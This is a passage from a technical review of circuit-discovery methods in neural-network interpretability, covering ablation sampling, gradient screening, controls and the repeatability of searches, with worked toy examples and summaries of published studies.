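In Kramár and colleagues' sampling method, each run removes each unit with probability p. A unit's score is the average damage in runs that removed it minus the average damage in runs that kept it, so every run contributes to every unit's score. Each run can also use a different input, so the number of runs needed doesn't automatically multiply with the number of inputs.

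The estimate is reliable if the effects of different units add up. On input A, h3 gets a score of 1 for any p. But h1 matters only when h2 is also missing, so its expected score is 4p, which is 2 when p is 0.5 and 0.04 when p is 0.01. As with Sobol indices, a small p hides redundant units, and a large p may stop the network from working.

Sampling is also noisy, because the other removals change the score too. At p = 0.01, if a unit's effect is as large as the typical spread of scores between runs, about 400 runs are enough to make the standard error half the size of the effect. If the effect is a tenth as large, the same relative precision takes about 40,000 runs.

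Kramár and colleagues describe another way to shorten searches over many inputs. In its simplest form, the researcher tests each unit on one randomly chosen input, then tests only the most promising units on all the inputs. With 100 inputs and the top 1% of units kept, this takes about 2n runs instead of 100n. Like averaging over a task, this method can miss units that are decisive on only a few inputs.

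The researchers compared these methods with gradient estimates in the Pythia models, counting the runs needed to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. Gradient estimates generally needed the fewest runs. For whole layers, where the researchers are less sure of the gradient estimates, they recommend ordinary ablation. If that takes too many runs, they suggest using blocks for a single pair of prompts and sampling for many pairs.

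### Screening by gradient

Screening means scoring every unit by gradient and ablating only those with the highest scores. Kramár and colleagues developed AtP* for this procedure. With 1,000 candidates in Llama, it takes about 1,000 runs instead of 458,752. A short list also makes full backward elimination practical, since 100 candidates need only 5,050 runs.

Screening misses an important unit if its score is too low to make the shortlist. In Zhang and Wang's example from GPT-2's names task, one attention head ranks 7th by its true effect but 27th by gradient, so a shortlist of 20 would miss it and a shortlist of 30 would include it. It therefore helps to test more candidates than the number of important units the researcher expects to find.

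Zhang and Wang propose a correction based on the second derivative of the output score. To save computation, they correct only estimates with a high reliability score (a high score means the estimate is unreliable). On GPT-2's names task, this achieved 97 per cent of the improvement with a reported 28 per cent of the computation. However, the reliability score is the size of the correction divided by that of the original estimate, so computing it already requires the correction. By their count, this takes one forward and two backward passes per head, while ablating the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. If the aim is to measure individual units, the extra computation is better used for ablations.

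*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) uses some of those ablations to improve the remaining estimates. On a single prompt, it corrects them by the median error in a small sample. This correction can't single out a unit whose score is unusually wrong. Over many prompts, the method learns each component's recurring error from a few measured prompts, so it could find a unit that the gradient regularly underestimates. Learning these errors takes extra runs, which are worthwhile only in long analyses.

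A longer list won't help much if an important unit's gradient score is close to zero. Saturation, for example, gives h1 a score of 0 on input B. Relevance patching, which *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses to choose neurons, would also miss h1. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that this method needs only one backward pass. During that pass, the method treats each nonlinearity as a fixed multiplier. For a ReLU the multiplier is 1 or 0, as in an ordinary gradient, so h1 still scores 0.

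On input A, h1 and h2 both score 0 because they are redundant, so a shortlist of two would contain h3 and h4. Ablating each of these confirms their effects of 1 and −1 but gives no information about h1 and h2. One more run, with the whole shortlist ablated, leaves y at 4, so units outside the shortlist must be producing the prediction.

Recomputing the gradients after each removal can find units like h2, whose gradient score rises from 0 to 4 once h1 is gone (taking the slope of a ReLU at zero to be 0, as standard software does). Each update takes only one forward and one backward pass. But the search has to remove h1 first, and in a large model thousands of units may rank above h1.

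### A search over ten million prompts

Shilov and colleagues combined screening with a way of grouping neurons to search Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts. Half came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical text, and they added about 500,000 prompts for particular behaviours. Single ablations would have taken about 4.6 trillion runs. Their search worked as follows:

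1. Compute a gradient score for every neuron at the last token of each prompt, and keep the top five in each layer.
2. Build a graph that connects neurons that appear together in these selections more often than chance would predict.
3. Divide the graph into groups of closely connected neurons, which the researchers call communities.
4. Test the groups by ablation on ten million further prompts.

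The first step needs only one forward and one backward pass per prompt. It ranks neurons within each layer, so it can select a neuron that doesn't score high across the whole model. This may have helped the search find the "an" neurons, since removing any one of them did almost no damage in the subset experiment. But the search can't find a neuron that never ranks among the top five in its layer.

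Neurons that are often selected will often appear together by chance, so the second step corrects for how common each one is. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 100,000 of ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they would appear together on about 1,000 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 32. Appearing together on 1,300 prompts is 9.5 standard deviations above that. Shilov and colleagues kept connections that were at least 8 standard deviations above the number expected by chance, provided the neurons appeared together on at least five prompts. Without this minimum, two neurons selected on only 100 prompts each would pass after appearing together once.

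They found the groups with Leiden, a standard community-detection algorithm. Its resolution setting determines how strong the connections within a group must be, so higher settings produce smaller groups. No single setting suited every behaviour, so they combined the results from six settings. They discarded groups of more than 128 neurons and set aside 17 general-purpose neurons, which ranked in the top five on more than 20 per cent of prompts.

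Each group then had to pass three tests on the same prompt and in the same layers:

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the tested layers | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Group necessity | The group | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the general-purpose neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the group and the general-purpose neurons | At most 0.2 |

If the model was originally certain of its prediction, a divergence of 0.7 means the word's probability has fallen to about 0.50, and 0.2 means it has fallen to about 0.82. As with the "an" neurons, the layer test rules out layers where any group would count as sufficient.

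A group could pass in all its layers or in only some of them, so the researchers tried every unbroken stretch of the group's list of layers. A group in six layers has 21 such stretches. To save runs, they tested a group only on prompts where at least one of its neurons had ranked in the top five. This makes the tests depend on gradient scores again, because a group that matters on a prompt isn't tested there if all its neurons score too low.

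With six resolution settings, at least one group passed on 10.3 per cent of the new prompts. The best single setting covered 5.7 per cent, and adding eight more settings to the six raised the total by less than 0.1 points. Requiring the same group to pass in at least four layers reduced coverage to 8.7 per cent, and limiting groups to 16 neurons reduced it to 6.7 per cent. A prompt counts as covered even if the group accounts for only one layer's contribution, so these figures don't mean that the groups fully explain the predictions.

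When a search tries thousands of groups over many stretches of layers, some will pass by chance. To estimate how many, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between groups within each layer, keeping the groups' sizes and layers and how often each neuron appeared. In the earlier one-million-prompt comparison of scoring methods, the original groups covered about 10 per cent of prompts and the shuffled groups about 3 per cent.

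The search may still have missed groups on the remaining 90 per cent of prompts. A behaviour that occurs on fewer than five of the ten million prompts can't produce a connection in the graph. Each neuron also belongs to only one group at each resolution setting, so a neuron with several roles can end up in a different group from neurons it works with.

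## Checking the result: controls and repeatability

Shilov and colleagues used shuffled groups to estimate how many of their groups passed by chance. A search on a single prediction needs similar comparisons, because it will usually return some set of units even if those units aren't special. Controls test the set that the search found, and repeating the search tests whether the method would find it again.

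### Random sets of the same size

Removing enough units will change almost any prediction. To find out whether the choice of units matters, the researcher also removes many random sets of the same size. On input A, where h = (1, 1, 1, 0.5) and y = 4, only one of the six possible pairs of first-layer units changes the prediction when removed. That pair is h1 and h2, so it passes the control. Keeping h3 alone preserves the prediction, but so does keeping h1 or h2 alone. Since three of the four units are sufficient on their own, this result does little to distinguish h3 from a randomly chosen unit.

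In Oskin's main model, removing random components changed at most 5 per cent of predictions, however many he removed. Removing the 128 components with the largest contributions changed nearly all predictions. Random sets of eight components reproduced the token on none of the 115 predictions he tested, so at 95 per cent confidence they would succeed on fewer than about 2.6 per cent of such predictions.

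The number of random sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If a set does more damage than each of 20 random ones, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. Getting below 1 per cent takes at least 100 random sets.

Each random set should also have the same number of units in each layer as the set under test. Otherwise the comparison may only show that some layers matter more than others. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* matched its random sets by size only. For four of the six text generators, 30 to 36 per cent of the neurons it selected most consistently were in BERT's last layer, which holds 8 per cent of all the neurons. When the study copied activations into the selected neurons, part of their advantage over random ones could therefore be due to their layer.

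Random units are a weak control, even when drawn from the same layers, because most of them hardly affect any given prediction. Ablating a set of general-purpose neurons would change the prediction more than ablating random units, even if those neurons had no specific role in the behaviour under study. A stricter control uses equally active units, or units the search found for a different prediction.

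### The floor

A sufficiency test keeps a set of units and replaces the rest, but the network may make the same prediction with nothing kept. The floor is the share of predictions for which this happens, and it was 12 per cent in Oskin's baseline. With every unit and attention channel at the position set to zero, the model could still use the current token, which for some tokens is enough to predict the next one. On each of these predictions, his search returned a set with one member, which would have looked like a very small circuit without the baseline.

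The floor depends on the replacement value. When Oskin replaced the removed components with a linear prediction of each layer's output, the model got a quarter of the predictions right with no components kept. As shown earlier, keeping no components on input A gives y = 0 when the replacement values are zeros but y = 3.5 when they are means, which is enough to predict the class. A researcher therefore has to measure the floor again after changing the replacement value, and exclude the predictions that are still correct with no components kept.

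The faithfulness formula subtracts the score with no units kept, which corrects for that baseline but can make the result very sensitive to changes in y. With mean ablation on input A, the outputs of the empty set and the whole network differ by only 0.5, so a change of 0.5 in y changes faithfulness by 1.

### Harm to other outputs

Removing units may lower the target's score because it disrupts the whole network. A specificity control compares the harm to the target with the harm to other outputs. The comparison works best when the other outputs are similar to the target and come from the same run.

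Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) had such a pair of outputs in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*. They trained an eight-layer transformer to solve Sudoku puzzles and found 91 neurons in its last layer that respond when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. Each of the 81 cells has one or two of these neurons. They collected 1,000 held-out board positions in which two cells were ready to fill, then set the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill to their mean activations.

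| Output | Change in logit |
|---|---|
| Correct digit in the cell whose neurons they ablated | −11.4 |
| Correct digit in the other cell | +0.66 |

The probability of the first placement fell by 0.59. General damage would have lowered both logits, and a change in normalization would have scaled both in the same direction, so neither can explain the result.

The neurons are specific to a cell, but their output weights raise the scores of all nine digits for that cell by nearly the same amount. Before the last block of units, the correct digit already ranked first among the nine in 98.8 per cent of cases. The neurons therefore make the model fill that cell, while earlier layers determine the digit. If Kniazev and Fijalkow had compared the correct digit only with other digits in the same cell, they would have seen little effect.

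Three attention heads were tested in the same way. One head lowers the logits of digits that already appear in rows 7 to 9. Ablating it raised the logits of illegal placements by 1.69 in the region it covers, but lowered them by 0.22 in a region of the same type that it doesn't cover.

Ordinary text rarely provides such a well-matched second output. Oskin used the average change in all the other logits. This average is easy to compute, but it can hide serious harm to the logits of a few related words. Measuring the effect on those words separately would reveal the harm.

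### Inputs the search has not seen

A search picks the units with the highest scores, and some scores are high by luck. Suppose none of 10,000 units has any real effect, so the scores contain only random error. The highest score will still be nearly four standard errors above zero. Measuring that unit again on new inputs will give a result close to zero.

Testing new inputs can also distinguish between sets of units that look equally good on one input. On input A, h1 and h2 are each sufficient. On input B, where h = (2, 0, 1, 0.5), keeping only h1 gives y = 4, but keeping only h2 gives 0.

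Mueller and colleagues build this control into their benchmark. Researchers find circuits on a training set, adjust their methods on a validation set, and check the results on a public test set. A final test set is private, so nobody can adjust a method to fit it. For the names task, the private set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public training and test sets, which should expose a circuit that works only for particular names.

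In each test, the BERT study selected neurons using four families of text generators and held out the fifth. A classifier that used only the 91 to 125 selected neurons was right on 76 to 94 per cent of the held-out texts, compared with 89 to 99.7 per cent for one that used all 9,216. The selected neurons evidently carry information that applies to unfamiliar generators, though this doesn't show that the full classifier needs them.

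A good average on new inputs can hide many failures. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, re-examined a circuit that an earlier team had found in GPT-2 for the names task. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that the circuit recovered. The circuit did well on average, but scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of per cent. Those extreme scores probably come from prompts where the full model hardly prefers either name, because calculating the percentage then means dividing by a number close to zero.

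The order of averaging matters for a similar reason. Suppose the full model's lead for the right name is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit's lead is 2 and 3. Averaging the leads first gives a recovery of 100 per cent, because both averages are 2.5. Calculating the recovery for each prompt first gives 50 and 300 per cent, which average to 175 per cent. Averaging the percentages also gave substantially higher scores on the real circuit.

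### How much two searches overlap

A set can pass all these controls and still be only one of many that would. To find out, the researcher repeats the search and compares the results, usually with the Jaccard index:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard index of two sets of units is the number of units in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Two sets of six units that share three have an index of 3/9, or 0.33. For two random sets of n units from a much larger total N, the index is about n/(2N) on average, so a low value can still be far above chance.

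In Oskin's test with two starting points, the overlap averaged 0.31, compared with 0.0004 for random sets, but it varied widely. Roughly half the pairs of sets shared at least half their members, and a fifth shared none. The researcher should therefore report the spread as well as the average.

### Changing the inputs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) repeated gradient-based circuit searches on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. One way they varied the inputs was the bootstrap, which draws a new dataset from the original with replacement, so some inputs appear several times and others not at all. The table gives the overlap averaged over the models and tasks.

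| Change to the inputs | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.56 |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 |

Bootstrapping the original inputs changes the circuit more than replacing them with a new dataset of the same size. This may be partly because a bootstrap sample omits about 37 per cent of the original inputs on average, which leaves it with fewer distinct examples.

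To find where the instability starts, Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of removing each connection in GPT-2 on individual inputs. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across inputs was about half the mean. Gradient estimates varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, averaging over 100 inputs leaves a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. Two connections whose true averages differ by a few per cent will then often swap places in the ranking, and a swap near the cut-off changes which one the circuit includes.

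The study tested connections between attention heads and blocks of units, but a search for single units has the same problem because it also averages varying scores and applies a cut-off.

### Changing the settings

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For one version of Llama completing a range of years, one search returned a circuit of 28 connections. Another search, which used the median score instead of the sum and counterfactual replacement values instead of means, returned 10. The two circuits shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. They matched the full model about equally well, differing from its answer on 19 and 20 per cent of inputs.

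The index exaggerates the disagreement because it also falls when the sets differ in size. Even if all 10 connections had been among the 28, it would have been only 0.36. A researcher who changes the threshold should therefore also report what share of the smaller set appears in the larger one. Here, that share was still only 30 per cent.

A score can also move when the circuit stays the same. The earlier team had reported that the names circuit recovered 87 per cent of GPT-2's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues varied how they ablated everything outside it:

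- Cutting individual connections gave higher scores than replacing whole components, with a median well over 100 per cent in one version.
- Resampled values gave lower scores than means.
- Ablating at every token position gave lower scores than distinguishing between the positions specified by the circuit.

Some combinations gave scores below zero. If the original researchers had seen such scores, they might have rejected the circuit or added other connections to it. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as the researcher defined it. For example, if the circuit is a set of connections, the test should cut connections.

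There may be no single right replacement value. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program instead of training. At each token, it computes what share of the characters so far are x. One connection carries only the token's position, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, while replacing it with zeros destroys the information, so the connection seems essential. Three search methods appeared to make mistakes when judged against the answer for zeros, but were perfect when judged against the answer for resampling, which they had used or approximated. Two searches that use different replacement values may therefore disagree and both be correct.

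*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examined several such choices in one model on one task, including the score, the replacement value, the threshold and the wording of the prompts. The resulting circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. This suggests that the searches found some real structure in the model, but the gap is modest and may differ for other models and tasks.

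### Changing the training seed

A new training seed gives the network different initial weights and often a different order of training data. Across seeds, the researcher can compare how many units the search finds, which layers they are in, and what happens when the researcher removes them. The researcher can't compare the sets of units from different seeds unit by unit, because a unit's position within its layer is arbitrary. Exchanging h1 and h2, along with their weights, would give the same network.

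The copies should also perform equally well. Oskin scored how well a unit's weights identify the inputs that activate it. The score was higher in the three copies he had discarded for poor predictions (41 to 49) than in the five he kept (34 to 38), so an unusually clear result from one seed may be a sign of bad training.

### An unstable method or several valid answers

When two searches give different results, one may be wrong, or both may be right. In a small enough network, researchers can check every possible answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network and found 85 that gave the right answer every time. They also tried to explain each circuit as a series of logic gates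 and found an average of 535.8 consistent explanations per circuit.

The evidence therefore supported more than one explanation, a problem known as non-identifiability. In further experiments, the median number of explanations rose from 38 with two units per layer to 910,000 with five, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

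Such counts can exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a harmless unit to a valid set produces another valid set. On input A, 13 of the 16 possible sets of first-layer units preserve the prediction, but only h1, h2 and h3 alone are minimal. The researchers didn't require the study's 85 circuits to be minimal, so some may contain others. The study also used very small networks, although the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in the final layers of a larger one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

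In a large network, nobody can list all the answers, but several checks help distinguish the two explanations:

| Check | Unstable method | Several valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Use more inputs in each search | Overlap keeps rising | Overlap levels off below 1 |
| Test every set on the same new inputs | Some sets fail | All sets pass |
| Compare many pairs of sets | Overlaps vary around one value | Sets fall into a few clusters |
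| Use a more accurate scoring method | Overlap rises | Overlap changes little |

On input A, a search that breaks ties at random returns h1 half the time and h2 the other half. The overlap between two runs is either 1 or 0 and averages 0.5, and running more searches won't raise that average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard found that the overlaps for GPT-2 sometimes formed clusters, as they would if there were several valid answers. They caution that a few connections near the cut-off could produce the same pattern.

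*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that some of the instability comes from the method. Its modified scoring method, CEAP, found circuits that varied less between samples of the data than a standard method's did and were about as faithful. The study also found that prompts built from different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so if a dataset mixes templates, the result may depend on how many of each kind the sample contains. Searching each template separately removes this source of variation.

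Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested different circuits on the same inputs. They ran ACDC on Pythia models as they continued a sequence of tokens that had appeared earlier in the prompt. The tokens came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Three runs for each of the five models and five kinds of input produced 75 circuits.

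The circuits for different bands looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found only for one band also improved performance on the others. The connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that functioned the same way. The researchers conclude that each search finds one of several interchangeable circuits.

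A test that finds no difference may be too weak to detect one, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also tried their method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or recall a memorized pairing, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the method detected the difference. On the original task, the method could still have missed advantages of less than about 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model.

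The test also has to keep only the connections that the search selected. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from each selected component. Doing that here raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. With so many extra connections, very different circuits can all appear to work.

*Explanation Multiplicity* found the opposite for its own circuits, which differed in behaviour as well as in components. Their behaviour agreed hardly more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement). The two studies may not conflict. Bayat Makou and colleagues changed only the inputs, while *Explanation Multiplicity* also considered different scores and replacement values, so its searches may have been looking for different things.

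### A stable set can be unnecessary

Repeated searches can return the same units even if those units aren't necessary for the output. On input A, a search that breaks ties by taking the first unit on the list will return h1 every time. The overlap between runs is 1, but removing h1 has no effect because h2 works just as well.

The BERT study found the same combination of stability and redundancy on a larger scale. It selected neurons in 15 runs for each text generator, combining five data splits with three random seeds. The average overlap between runs was 0.67 to 0.76, compared with 0.003 to 0.005 for random sets, and 45 to 62 neurons appeared in at least 80 per cent of the runs. Yet replacing the selected neurons with their means barely lowered accuracy for five of the six generators, and lowered it by 1.06 percentage points for the sixth, Cohere.

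This is partly because the selection method penalizes the classifier for using many neurons. When several neurons carry similar information, the method tends to keep the most useful one and drop the others. It can keep the same one in every run even though the others would have done nearly as well.

Several features of the study limit what can be concluded from it. Any two runs shared on average at least about three quarters of their training data, which makes high overlap between their selected neurons easier to achieve. The researchers had also chosen the strength of the penalty and the number of examples partly to maximize this overlap. In the ablation test, they replaced the neurons selected in each run rather than the more stable group that appeared in at least 80 per cent of runs. They measured the effect with a probe, a separate classifier that reads BERT's activations, so the test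 doesn't show whether BERT depends on those neurons to produce its own output.

### Reporting how often each unit appears

Publishing only one set hides all this variation. A more informative report gives each unit's selection frequency, which is the share of searches that included it. To measure it:

1. Fix the output score, the replacement value, the units under test and the rule for stopping. Set some inputs aside for the final test.
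2. Draw at least 100 bootstrap samples from the remaining inputs.
3. Run the whole search on each sample, including the scoring, with a random starting point where the method has one and random tie-breaking.
4. Record every set and calculate each unit's selection frequency. Calculate the overlap between all pairs of sets and compare it with the overlap between random sets of the same sizes.
5. Change one setting at a time, such as the threshold or the replacement value, and report those results separately.
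6. Choose the units to report, then test them together on the inputs set aside in step 1.

With 100 searches, a frequency of 50 per cent has a standard error of 5 points. With 15 searches, as in the BERT study, a frequency of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 10 points, so whether a neuron passes an 80 per cent cut-off depends partly on chance. A search on a single prediction has no dataset to resample, but the researcher can still vary the starting point and the order in which ties are broken, and repeat the search on paraphrases that lead to the same prediction.

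*CIRCUS* (2026) calculates such frequencies for connections over a range of settings and sorts the connections into core, contingent and noise. The frequencies depend on which settings the researcher includes, so adding ten nearly identical settings would make the connections they all select look more reliable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeats the search with random parts of the data deleted and keeps only the components whose selection frequency exceeds a threshold. The study ran this procedure 40 times on each of 100 image classes and got very similar circuits. Much of that stability comes from the procedure itself, which leaves out components with inconclusive results.

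Leaving out uncertain units can also discard the ones that matter. On input A, h1 and h2 each have a frequency of 50 per cent, so a cut-off of 80 per cent removes both and leaves an empty set. Publishing the individual sets avoids this problem, because readers can see that every search returned either h1 or h2, but never both. Step 6 would also reveal the mistake, because the network doesn't predict the class when no units are kept.

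Méloux, Portet and Peyrard tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. But if a network has two equally good sets of units with few units in common, and the search returns each about half the time, the average overlap will stay below 0.8 however accurate the search is. A low overlap is therefore a reason to check whether the returned sets form clusters, and to test the different sets on the same inputs, before concluding that the method is at fault.

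### What a report must state

- The model, the training seed if known, the inputs, and any predictions left out, with the reason.
- The output score, replacement value, token positions, threshold and search method.
- The units found and the layers they are in.
- How many random sets the researcher tested, how they were matched, and how they performed.
- The floor, and the harm to other outputs.
- The average and spread of the results on inputs that the search did not use.
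- How often each unit appeared in repeated searches, and how much the sets overlapped compared with chance.
- Which changes to the settings altered the result.
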